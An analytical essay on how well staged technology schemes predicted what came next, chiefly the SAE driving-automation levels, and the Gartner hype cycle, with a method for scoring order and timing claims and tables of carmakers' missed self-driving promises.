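# How well staged technology roadmaps have predicted what came next

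## What a staged roadmap claims and how it can be checked

A stage narrative describes a technology as a series of numbered or named stages leading from the present to a stated end point. Self-driving cars have six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The analyst firm Gartner draws a "hype cycle" of five phases that new technologies are supposed to pass through. The web has had a 1.0, a 2.0 and a disputed 3.0. In July 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told its staff it would track its progress towards human-level AI in five levels. Executives use these schemes to explain where their company stands, and investors use them to guess what comes next. Many of the schemes are now old enough for us to check whether the stages came in the stated order and on time, and whether investment followed the scheme regardless of whether they did.

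A familiar example of a staged sequence is that babies sit, then crawl, then stand, then walk. The *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006) followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States, with assessments monthly in the first year and every two months in the second. About 90% of the children reached five of the six milestones in a common sequence, so the order mostly holds. The timing varies much more, and the normal window for walking alone runs from 8.2 to 17.6 months. The study also found that 4.3% of the children never crawled on hands and knees. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has since dropped crawling from its milestone checklists. Iowa State University Extension's *Changes to CDC milestones* (2022) explains that this is because the age range is wide and some typically developing children skip crawling.

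Researchers could watch hundreds of children before they settled on a chart of infant milestones. A new technology develops once, so anyone who numbers its stages in advance can rely only on analogies.

### Taxonomies, plans and forecasts

A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting things. By itself, it doesn't show which category will fill first. For example, the Beaufort scale sorts wind into forces from 0 to 12, but that doesn't mean the weather is heading towards force 12.

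The levels of driving automation are formally a taxonomy, but they have also been presented as a progression. SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the car and aerospace industries, first published them in 2014. The current version, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), states that the numbers do not imply merit, sophistication or "order of deployment". Yet it also credits SAE with adding "a step-wise progression through the levels" to an earlier German scheme, and SAE's flyer for the original standard, *Automated Driving*, advertised that progression too. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), a paper meant to clear up the terminology, describes Level 3 (the car drives, but a person must take over on request) as a "perhaps necessary" transitional step towards the higher levels.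 The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already judged in 2012 that levels of autonomy were "unproductive" as a basis for a developmental roadmap, in a passage that *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes.

Planners use "roadmap" to mean a different sort of document, one that firms work to. Garcia and Bray (1997) set out the method for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, in *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*. The planners start from a need, set performance targets with dates, list the technologies that might meet them and recommend which to fund. Garcia and Bray distinguished this from an emerging technology roadmap, which forecasts how a single technology will develop and assumes that uses for it will be found. Most of what companies now present as roadmaps is of the emerging sort. Garcia and Bray also noted that a roadmap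 makes a good marketing tool.

The chip industry is the classic case. American chip makers built their roadmap through committees and a workshop in 1992, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Introduction to technology roadmapping* recounts. The international version, the ITRS, grew out of a 1998 invitation to the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2013 Edition* (2013) lists hundreds of contributing engineers and includes a table of technology targets and two dated horizons, one up to 2020 and the other from 2021 to 2028. If the firms that must carry out a schedule also plan and spend by it, the schedule may come true partly for that reason, which makes the roadmap self-fulfilling. A date met this way is good evidence that the industry coordinated but weaker evidence of foresight.

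Unlike a plan, a forecast describes what will happen whether or not anyone works to bring it about. The hype cycle is a forecast, because Gartner offers it as a view of how a technology "will evolve over time".

### Order, timing and end point

A numbered series of stages can contain three claims, and its author can be right about one and wrong about the others. An order claim, which the numbering may state or only imply, is that stage *n* will arrive before stage *n*+1. A timing claim gives a date or an interval by which a stage will arrive. The third claim is that the final stage will arrive at all, which people seldom dispute because that stage looks as certain as the rest. In the case of the driving levels, people inside the industry have doubted that the final stage, Level 5, will arrive. Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, two social researchers writing in Technology and Society, quote John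 Krafcik, then head of the self-driving company Waymo, as saying in 2018 that he was not sure anyone would ever reach it. Even the SAE committee concedes that the literal requirement, to drive anywhere a typically skilled person can, might be impossible to meet without some practical allowances.

Gartner makes all three claims explicitly. Its phases come in a fixed order and end on a "Plateau of Productivity", and passing through them often takes three to five years, according to *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024). The same page adds that some innovations "fall off along the way", which makes the cycle hard to refute unless somebody counts how many do.

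OpenAI's scheme is less explicit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, which first reported it, lists the levels as conversational AI, "Reasoners", "Agents", systems that come up with innovations, and "Organizations", with no dates. The order is only implied, but levels for tracking progress are hard to read any other way. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this order. It argues that plenty of organisations run grocery stores or taxi fleets without a single PhD on staff, so an AI should not need doctoral-level reasoning before it can do an organisation's work. It adds that the "levels" are probably marketing.

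Most of these schemes are vendor-defined, meaning that parties who sell, fund or advise on the technology drew them up, so that suspicion is worth taking seriously. The label covers analyst firms and standards committees staffed largely by manufacturers. It fits SAE only loosely, since the experts on its committees sit as individuals rather than as delegates of their employers, although one of their guiding principles was consistency with current industry practice. It fits others closely. The phrase "Web 2.0" came out of a brainstorming session between a publisher and an events company, which led first to the Web 2.0 Conference, according to O'Reilly's *What Is Web 2.0* (2005). In a16z crypto's *Why Web3 Matters*, the investor Chris Dixon divides the web's history into three eras and closes by calling this "a great time to get involved". Dixon's funds for web3, a term for a web built on blockchains,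 had more than $7 billion under management, according to Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) in *Future of Crypto, Blockchain & Web3 w/ Chris Dixon*. OpenAI planned to show its levels to investors. The chip roadmap is the exception, since five regional chip-industry associations sponsored it for "technology assessment only", according to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2009 Edition* (2009), and its main readers were the people who had to do the work.

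| Scheme | Who drew it up | What they sold or funded | Order claim | Timing claim | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE driving levels | Standards committee | Copies of the standard | Denied in the text, implied by the numbers | None | Implied |
| Hype cycle | Analyst firm | Research and advice | Open | Open | Open, with exceptions |
| Web 2.0 | Publisher and conference organiser | Books and conferences | After the fact | None | None |
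| Web3 | Venture investor | Stakes in web3 companies | Open | Past eras only | Open |
| Semiconductor roadmap | Chip makers' associations | Chips | Open | Open | None; each edition looks further ahead |
| Mobile generations (1G to 5G) | Telecoms firms and the UN's telecoms agency | Networks and handsets | Open | Open | None |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | Trade and industry ministry, with computer makers | Research funding, computers | Implied | Open | Open |
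| OpenAI's five levels | Company executives | AI models | Implied | None in the levels | Implied |
| Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | AI researchers at the company | AI models | Largely true by definition | None | Implied |
| Nvidia's waves of AI | Chip company | AI chips | Open | Loose | Implied |

### Counting open pairs

A fair test of an order claim uses the scheme as first published and only the stages that nobody had reached by then. If there are *k* such stages, they form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. Pairs in which one stage contains the other by definition are excluded, which leaves the open pairs, the only ones whose order was a real forecast. Each stage is dated by the year of its first real deployment, meaning the first time that people outside the developer's own staff could rely on it for its ordinary purpose. An on-stage demonstration does not count. The score is the share of open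 pairs that came in the stated order. A random order would get half of them right on average, so the scheme has to score above half to beat chance. For a timing claim, the error is the actual year minus the promised year.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a maker of kitchen robots had published four stages in 2010, when none of them existed.

| Stage | Promised | First real deployment | Error in years |
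|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Washes dishes | 2012 | 2013 | +1 |
| 2. Fries food | 2014 | 2018 | +4 |
| 3. Chops vegetables | 2016 | 2021 | +5 |
| 4. Takes spoken orders | 2018 | 2015 | −3 |

The roadmap's four stages form six pairs, and each pair can be checked for whether its stages arrived in the predicted order. Dishwashing came before the other three stages, as predicted, and frying came before chopping, so four pairs are right. Spoken orders arrived before both frying and chopping, so two are wrong. A random ordering would get three pairs right on average. Of the 24 possible orderings of four stages, 9 get at least four pairs right, so chance alone would do as well as the company more than a third of the time. Even a perfect score would occur by chance once in 24 times. One roadmap this short therefore provides little evidence, which is a reason to examine many of them, including some that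 did well.

The company's timing predictions were off by an average of 3.25 years, ignoring whether they were early or late. If early and late errors cancel, the average is 1.75 years late, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they were.

The company's score would mean less if dishwashing robots had already been on sale in 2008 and the company had listed them as stage 1 only to give its roadmap a starting point. Three of its four correct pairs involved dishwashing. Those pairs would no longer count as successful predictions, because a stage that already exists is bound to come before stages that don't. Without them, the company would have one correct pair out of three, which is worse than guessing.

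People named "Web 1.0" after that stage had happened, so the label predicted nothing. O'Reilly and colleagues arrived at it by listing existing companies and services in two columns. In Dixon's version, web1 ended around 2005 and web2 around 2020, which leaves only web3 still to come. Events can show whether web3 arrives, but they can't show whether Dixon got the order right, because that would require at least two future stages.

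Stages that contain one another inflate a roadmap's apparent accuracy just as much. Bloomberg mentions that Google DeepMind researchers had proposed tiers of AI that include "expert" and "superhuman". A system better than every human is at least as good as an expert, so AI cannot reach the superhuman tier before the expert tier. The top two driving levels are similar. Level 4, unlike Level 5, has a limited operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the feature. A car that could drive itself everywhere could also drive itself around Phoenix. SAE's labels exclude one another, but Level 5 ability includes Level 4 ability, so it is close to logically necessary that Level 4 ability comes first.

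Movable thresholds are the hardest to guard against. A threshold is the test for whether a stage has been reached, and changing it can change the order in which stages count as reached. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) describes the agents in OpenAI's levels as "systems that can take actions", while Bloomberg describes them as taking actions for several days on a user's behalf. A short script that sends an email arguably meets the first definition, which would put agents well ahead of doctoral-level reasoners. Under the second, the order could easily be reversed. "Human-level" is a similarly movable threshold because AI systems tend to have jagged capability, meaning they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. The date on which a system became "human-level" therefore depends on who picks the tasks.

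The driving levels have the same problem. SAE holds that no complete set of tests can verify a feature's level, and that the manufacturer assigns it by design intent. Under that rule, a prototype built for Level 4 is a Level 4 feature from its first drive, even with a safety driver at the wheel. Stayton and Stilgoe read the definitions differently and put such a car no higher than Level 3. Depending on the reading, the date when Level 4 arrived can differ by years. The definitions also change. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, told Autonomous Vehicle International that the standard had evolved to align with "developing technologies and deployment strategies". The best available defence is to fix the threshold before looking up any dates, using the wording from the time of publication. If two reasonable readings of that wording reverse the order of a pair, the pair should not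 count as a success.

### Poor forecasts, useful words

A staged scheme can fail all of these tests and still be useful as vocabulary. The SAE committee said it numbered the levels to clarify the human driver's role, help lawmakers decide what a rule covers, and save time in conversation. None of these purposes depends on which level comes first. A person in the car has to watch the road at Level 2 but not at Level 4 inside the operational design domain, and that would be true even if Level 4 had arrived first. Stayton and Stilgoe, who think the levels make a poor roadmap, grant that the levels gave engineers a "much-needed language".

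Vocabulary can fail too, but the test is whether people who use the same word mean the same thing. Developers used "Level Four" for both Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on dedicated lanes at Heathrow Airport, though the two had little in common. The label was of little use without knowing where and in what conditions the vehicle could drive.

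## The SAE levels of driving automation

The SAE driving levels are probably the most widely quoted numbered scheme, and companies have now sold products at most of them. SAE sorts automated driving features by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and reacts to what happens on it, and who takes over when the equipment fails or the car is about to leave its operational design domain.

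| Level | SAE's name | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over | Where it works | Nearest US level of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited | 1 |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | 2 |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person on standby | Limited | 3 |
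| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited | 4 |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive | 4 |

Automatic emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation under the SAE levels, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. The levels apply to individual features, so one car can have features at several levels. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 assistance on highways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. "A Level 3 car" is shorthand for a car with at least one Level 3 feature.

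Numbered levels of automation are older than self-driving cars. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, credits the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who was working on remotely operated undersea machines in 1978. Two government bodies applied it to cars in 2013. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) described five categories, from "driver only" to full automation, and the US road safety agency, NHTSA, published five of its own, numbered 0 to 4. SAE's standard, J3016, followed in January 2014. Its task force adopted most of the German scheme, changed the names, added definitions and included a sixth level at the top.

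SAE's sixth level, Level 5, changed the end point of the scale. The highest category on the German BASt scale already allowed for limits, since a fully automated car would recognise when it was reaching the edge of what it could handle and bring itself to a safe state. A robotaxi that works only in the mapped parts of Phoenix would have been in that top category, but on SAE's scale it is Level 4, and nobody sells a Level 5 car. SAE added Level 5 because only a car at that level would do everything for someone who can't drive that a car does for someone who can.

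In section 8.3 of the 2021 text, under a heading that calls the levels "Nominal, Rather than Ordinal", SAE denies that they imply an "order of deployment" and adds that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2. That fits with the "step-wise progression" of section 8.14 if the progression is only in the definitions, with each level giving the machine one more job, whatever order companies build them in. But then "nominal" is the wrong word, because nominal labels, like the numbers on football shirts, have no order, while the machine's share of the work in SAE's table grows with each level. Readers therefore had some reason to take the levels for a sequence.

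### The order in which the levels arrived

Levels 0, 1 and 2 were on the road before SAE published anything. Adaptive cruise control, the usual example of Level 1, dates from the 1990s. For Level 2, Brad Templeton's *A Critique of NHTSA and SAE "Levels" of self-driving* cites the traffic-jam assistant in the 2014 Mercedes S-Class. Templeton, a persistent critic of the levels who worked on Google's early self-driving car project, instead cited Tesla's Autopilot, released in 2015, in Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE’s “levels” of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018). His earlier answer is better, because the S-Class assistant steered and kept its distance while the driver supervised, which is all that SAE's definition requires.

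Level 4 arrived in January 2014, the same month as the standard, when the French company Induct put a shuttle called the Navia on sale. The Navia had no steering wheel. Passengers summoned it by phone, and it drove itself among pedestrians and cyclists at up to about 20 km/h. Induct advised customers to run it on private roads, so there is reasonable doubt about whether it counts. If it doesn't, Level 4 arrived with Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. Waymo opened a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018 with safety drivers still at the wheel, and in October 2020 it began carrying the general public with nobody in the driver's seat.

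Level 3 came after both. From March 2021 Honda leased 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a feature that drove through motorway jams while the driver looked at a screen. Mercedes won German approval for its version, Drive Pilot, at the end of 2021. 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) calls Drive Pilot the world's first mass-produced, road-legal Level 3 system, which overlooks Honda. Drive Pilot became available to American drivers in late 2023, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW followed in Germany in spring 2024 with a feature for speeds up to 60 km/h, announced in BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023).

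Levels 3, 4 and 5 were therefore still to come when SAE published its levels. The order of Levels 4 and 5 is not counted, because Level 4 comes first by definition. The prediction that Level 3 would come before Level 5 has held, though this was an easy test because nobody has built Level 5. The prediction that it would come before Level 4 was wrong. One correct prediction out of two is the average result of random guessing.

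Level 4 came before Level 3 under most choices of threshold. The Navia preceded Honda's Level 3 car by seven years, and Waymo's driverless service preceded it by five months. SAE classifies a vehicle by its maker's design intent, so Waymo's supervised taxis of 2018 would also count as Level 4, which widens Waymo's lead to more than two years. One could object that the Navia went on sale so soon after SAE published the levels that the order was never an open question. But that would mean SAE placed a stage that already existed above one that didn't, which does little to defend the scheme. Level 3 came first only if we count just the cars that a private buyer can own, and J3016 doesn't support that restriction, since it gives campus shuttles and downtown delivery vehicles as examples of Level 4.

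### Why Level 3 proved harder than Level 4

Level 3 and Level 4 cars differ in what happens when something goes wrong. A Level 4 car handles the problem alone, for instance by pulling on to the shoulder, turning on its hazard lamps and calling for help. A Level 3 car alerts a person to take over, and that person may legitimately be watching a film. Drivers using Drive Pilot had ten seconds to respond, according to the car site EVMagz. In that time a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The car has to handle the problem itself over that distance, unless it detected the problem from further away. So a Level 3 car needs a good part of a Level 4 car's ability and a dependable human. The two levels also share some hardware. Mercedes told WardsAuto, a car industry publication, that raising its newest Level 2 system to Level 3 would mainly mean duplicating the steering,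 braking and power supply, so that the car can survive a failure in any of them.

Aviation research reviewed in *Unsafe At Any Level* gives little reason to expect drivers to be a dependable backup. Engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine for long stretches. They lose track of the situation, discount evidence that contradicts the machine, and in time lose the skills they would need in an emergency. The essay is about Level 2, where the driver is supposed to watch the road constantly, so it applies only partly to Level 3. Level 3 gives drivers some notice before they must take over, but it also lets them stop watching, so they know less about what is happening when the request comes. Templeton reported in Robohub that many people, Waymo included, thought nobody should ever build a car like this, because it hands control to a human at speed, and other kinds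 of automation tend to fail at such moments.

He also described the workaround that carmakers adopted. They limited Level 3 to traffic jams, where the handover happens at low speed and the car can stop if the driver doesn't respond. That made it safe enough for regulators to approve, but so limited that it was hardly worth buying. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that in the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, and with another vehicle in front to follow. It cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware.

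This can also be read as an ordinary commercial failure. Analysts at S&P Global (2026) conclude that the early Level 3 systems worked technically but did not earn enough to cover their costs. They blame expensive sensors, slow regulators, weak demand and liability, because the manufacturer is responsible for accidents while a Level 3 feature is on, whereas the driver is responsible at Level 2. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) is more critical and describes the handover problem as "managed rather than solved". The low speed limits support TechInsights' view, since manufacturers accepted liability mostly where a failed handover would do little harm. But speed was not the only problem, since Mercedes had raised its German limit to 95 km/h before it gave up, and the UN rules for Level 3 now allow up to 130 km/h in countries that have adopted them.

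Level 4 was possible early because SAE's definition leaves the size of the domain to the manufacturer. At 20 km/h, a shuttle can stop in three or four metres with moderate braking, so stopping is nearly always a safe response when the system cannot handle a situation. Railways automated earlier by running trains on tracks that other traffic cannot enter. Trains on London's Victoria Line have run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers on board since 1987. Robotaxi companies similarly choose and map an area, keep their cars inside it and have people on hand to help when one gets stuck. They also save the cost of a driver, whereas a Level 3 car still needs one in the seat.

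The SAE levels classify driving automation by how much work it leaves for the person, but the order in which systems arrived depended mostly on how hard the roads were to drive.

### Where the levels stand in late 2026

Carmakers are pulling back from Level 3. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW left it out of the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand but is still developing it. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its programme in 2025. Mercedes returned to Level 2 when it dropped Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, from the new S-Class, and accounts of its next step conflict. Company representatives told WardsAuto that they were working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. In November 2026, according to 快科技, Mercedes's technology chief said that the company would skip Level 3 and go straight to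 Level 4, with production cars some time after 2030.

Other carmakers, from China to North America, still say they intend to sell Level 3, and S&P Global expects better software and cheaper sensors to make later attempts more viable. But it forecasts that from 2026 to 2030 Level 3 will be a small niche and the mainstream will be "Level 2+", hands-free systems that still leave the driver responsible. These systems are the fastest-growing part of the market, and Mercedes calls its own "Level 2++". SAE forbids such labels, arguing that a feature either relies on the driver or doesn't and that in-between levels blur the line.

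Level 4 is a working business, at least in some cities. Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and cites Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars in ten of them. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day, but its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to the state regulators' data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

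Waymo's progress is now almost entirely growth within Level 4. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles across five service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The twelve areas whose size Herger lists totalled about 3,900 square kilometres at the start of September, or roughly 0.04% of US land area. That gives some idea of how far away Level 5 is, although most people also do most of their driving in a small part of the country.

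Tesla took the other route, building up from driver assistance. In August 2026 its taxis in Austin seemed to be running without supervision, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. On 3 September the company announced more than a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. On 2 November Fort Worth became the seventh city where the taxis run without a safety monitor in the car, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). All seven are in Texas and Florida. 界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026) counts eight cities by including California, where Tesla has not announced rides without a monitor. The company also says that buyers may get the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, by the end of the year, though Dow (2026), in *Tesla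 wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that they would have no way to use it.

Tesla's driverless cars are the best evidence that driver assistance grows into self-driving. In 2018 Templeton thought this was far from certain, and it has now partly happened. They are weaker evidence that the levels come in numbered order, because Tesla never sold a Level 3 feature first. They also arrived more than five years after those of Waymo, which had aimed at driverless cars from early on. Waymo's California rides in September outnumber the roughly one million miles Tesla had logged by the start of that month.

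### What the companies promised

SAE never attached dates to its levels. Companies did, and between 2015 and 2020 they did so constantly.

| Company and date | Promise | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Driverless taxis in parts of a few cities in 2026 | At least 8 years |
| Nissan, January 2016 | Automated driving in a single motorway lane in 2016 | On sale in 2016, with the driver supervising | 0 |
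| Nissan, January 2016 | Automated lane changes on motorways in 2018 | On sale in 2019, with the driver supervising | +1 year |
| Nissan, January 2016 | City intersections in 2020 | Not on sale by 2020 | Missed |
| BMW, July 2016 | Highly and fully automated driving in series production by 2021 | Level 3 in 2024, then dropped from the 7 Series in 2026 | +3 years for the lower half |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 ride-hailing car in service in 2021 | Cancelled | Never |
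| Tesla, October 2016 | A hands-off drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No drive in 2017 | Missed |
| Honda, June 2017 | Automated motorway driving in 2020 | 100 leased Level 3 cars in March 2021 | +1 year |
| Honda, June 2017 | Level 4 in private cars by about 2025 | None by 2025 | Missed |
| Audi, July 2017 | A Level 3 jam pilot in the A8 from 2018 | Never switched on for customers; abandoned in 2020 | Never |
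| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Driverless public rides in San Francisco in 2022, halted in 2023 | +3 years, without the scale |
| Waymo, March 2018 | A public robotaxi service in 2018 | December 2018 with safety drivers, 2020 without | 0 or +2 years |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | No robotaxis until 2025 | +5 years, without the million |

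Nissan kept one of these thirteen promises on time, for a Level 2 feature. Waymo kept another if operating with safety drivers counts. No company delivered early. This list of well-known announcements probably overstates the failure rate, because people remember broken promises better than kept ones, but even after a generous allowance for that, the errors are heavily skewed toward optimism.

Delays were similar for Level 3 and driverless taxis. Honda and BMW were one and three years late with Level 3, and Waymo and General Motors were two and three years late with driverless taxis. Afterwards, Waymo kept expanding while the Level 3 products disappeared. Audi's case also shows the risk of relying on company announcements. Templeton wrote in the spring of 2018 that Audi had declared it was selling Level 3. Dating Level 3 from that announcement would have put it in 2018, ahead of Waymo's driverless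 service, and made the SAE order look correct.

### What the critics blamed on the numbers

Templeton objected in Robohub that the levels define a car by what the human does in it, which he compared to defining the horseless carriage by the role of the horse. He also argued that numbering the levels made it look as though companies would build each one on top of the one below. Worst, in his view, the levels presented driver assistance as the foundation of self-driving. Carmakers' expertise was in driver assistance, and many of them liked the idea that they were already on the right path and ahead. Yet when Google pushed Nevada to pass the first law on self-driving cars, carmakers had treated the two as separate and made sure the law exempted their assistance systems.

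The charge that the numbers misled regulators rests mainly on NHTSA's 2013 policy. Templeton notes that it suggested states legalise Level 3 but not Level 4, which would have allowed a product that did not exist and kept the first real one off public roads. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the policy's suggestions were only advice, and Arizona and California later let Waymo run cars with nobody at the wheel. Templeton also thinks the levels played a small part in deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot, by encouraging drivers to see it as almost a self-driving car, though he concedes that carmakers' own publicity deserves a good deal of the blame. *Unsafe At Any Level* cites a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance, many of whom were willing to look away from the road. The survey is evidence that drivers over-trusted the systems, but not that they got the idea from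 SAE, whose chart most of them had presumably never seen.

Stayton and Stilgoe, the social researchers who thought the levels were a poor roadmap, object more to their direction than to their order. They argue that a scale ending in full automation makes more automation look like progress whether or not anyone needs it. It also draws attention to sensors and computing power and away from roads, signals, connections between vehicles and the behaviour of cyclists, which may determine whether a vehicle works in a given place. They would rather have companies state the conditions in which a vehicle can operate. Templeton reaches a similar position, with labels such as "Eyes Free on the Highway". Deployments so far support both proposals, since the Navia, Waymo and the jam pilots differ most in where and how fast they can drive.

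SAE replied in the standard itself, adding wording against reading the numbers as an order. Templeton says it did so partly at his urging, and his verdict was "Very good, but not enough." The 2021 edition also discourages the words "self-driving" and "autonomous", and rules out calling a slow shuttle in a fenced-off city centre "fully automated", but it keeps the numbers. There is a decent case for keeping them, because the line between Levels 2 and 3 now has legal consequences. The UN has one regulation for assistance systems that leave the driver responsible and another for Level 3, and S&P Global attributes much of the carmakers' behaviour to that distinction.

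### Argo AI, Cruise and the money

Ford promised $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in February 2017, six months after announcing a driverless car for 2021. Volkswagen later committed $2.6 billion in cash and assets. In October 2022 the two companies closed Argo, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, told investors that by one estimate the industry had put more than $100 billion into Level 4, yet no one had found a profitable business at scale. General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 and brought in SoftBank, Honda and Microsoft as investors. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and moved the work into its driver-assistance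 system.

The SAE levels appear often in company announcements, but that doesn't show they caused the investment. Ford's 2016 announcement specified Level 4, and when Ford closed Argo it said it was moving money from Level 4 to "L2+/L3". Teams in the Pentagon's robot races had built driverless prototypes by 2005, and Google started its project in 2009, before any of the levels for cars existed. Investors who believed in the numbered order and acted on it would have funded Level 3 first, but Argo went straight for Level 4. Cruise began with a highway driver-assistance kit for Audi cars, announced in 2014, and dropped it for driverless city cars with no Level 3 product in between. According to Templeton, almost everyone outside the car companies ignored the progression.

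The SAE levels more plausibly shaped the Level 3 programmes at Audi, BMW and Mercedes, where spending followed the numbers and led to a product that few people wanted. Even so, carmakers that already made cruise control would probably have added features one at a time without the levels, though nobody can observe the 2010s without J3016. Some customers paid in advance for a later stage. In 2018 Tesla was charging $5,000 for a "full self driving" package that Robohub describes as extra sensors and a promise of future software. When Tesla announced the hardware in October 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that it was enough for Level 5. Tesla therefore used the top of SAE's scale in its sales pitch, though buyers may have cared more about a car that drives itself than about the number.

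## The Gartner hype cycle

Gartner, which advises businesses on which technologies to buy, has sold the hype cycle as a forecast since 1995, whereas SAE's committee denied that its levels were one. Each year Gartner's analysts draw the same curve about a hundred times, for fields from energy to artificial intelligence, and mark how far along it they think each technology is. The best-known chart covers emerging technologies. For the 2024 edition, Gartner picked 25 of the more than 2,000 technologies it profiles (Gartner, 2024).

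Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the curve in 1995. Her colleague Mark Raskino says in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* that she had noticed press interest in a new technology tended to rise, fall and often vanish, and that the technology would start to reappear a year or two later. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrencies, says the graph was adapted from a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before it is useful to an IT department. Fosdick did not assume that every technology would become useful.

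### Five phases and two axes

Two Gartner analysts, Linden and Fenn, gave the fullest early description of the hype cycle in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003). They included rough adoption figures for the later phases.

| Phase | What happens | Share of the target audience using it |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or launch gets people talking, usually before there is a usable product | None |
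| Peak of Inflated Expectations | Start-ups crowd in and early users run into problems | Almost none |
| Trough of Disillusionment | Trials fail publicly, suppliers merge or close, the press loses interest | Under 5% |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Better products appear and more companies learn where they help | From under 5% to about 30% |
| Plateau of Productivity | Mainstream adoption begins | About 30% and rising |

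The horizontal axis is time. The vertical axis was "visibility" until 2009, when Gartner renamed it "expectations" because a technology in the trough can still be highly visible through bad press. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* reproduces that explanation. Raskino defines expectations as "people's belief in the future expected value of the thing". Each technology has its own vertical scale, so an obscure networking standard and a widely known technology can appear side by side at the peak.

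Technologies also move along the curve at different speeds, so Gartner's analysts give each one a symbol showing how many years they expect it to take to reach the plateau. The symbols range from less than two years to more than ten. SmartData Collective's *Gartner's 2012 hype cycle emerging technologies* explains that another symbol means "obsolete before plateau".

### A pattern and a date

A hype cycle chart therefore contains two forecasts that can fail separately. The first is that a typical technology goes through all five phases. The second is that a particular technology will reach the plateau within the stated number of years.

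Linden and Fenn stated the general pattern strongly. The chart, they wrote, sets the expectation that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, because the constant in the process is people. They then listed a good many exceptions:

- "Fast-track" technologies, such as instant messaging and text messages, skip the peak and the trough and mature with little fanfare.
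- "Phoenix" technologies cycle between enthusiasm and disillusionment again and again. Artificial intelligence was one of their examples.
- "Ghosts" basically work, but too few people want them. Video on demand was on this list in 2003.
- Some technologies become obsolete before the plateau because a rival replaces them.

Gartner's 2003 report already described technologies that become obsolete before the plateau, and its 2012 chart had a symbol for them, so Gerard is unfair to treat the category as a late admission made in a 2018 edition of the report. Raskino told The Irish Times that only about 40% of the innovations Gartner tracks reach the plateau. The drawing doesn't show this, because it has a single line that ends at the plateau.

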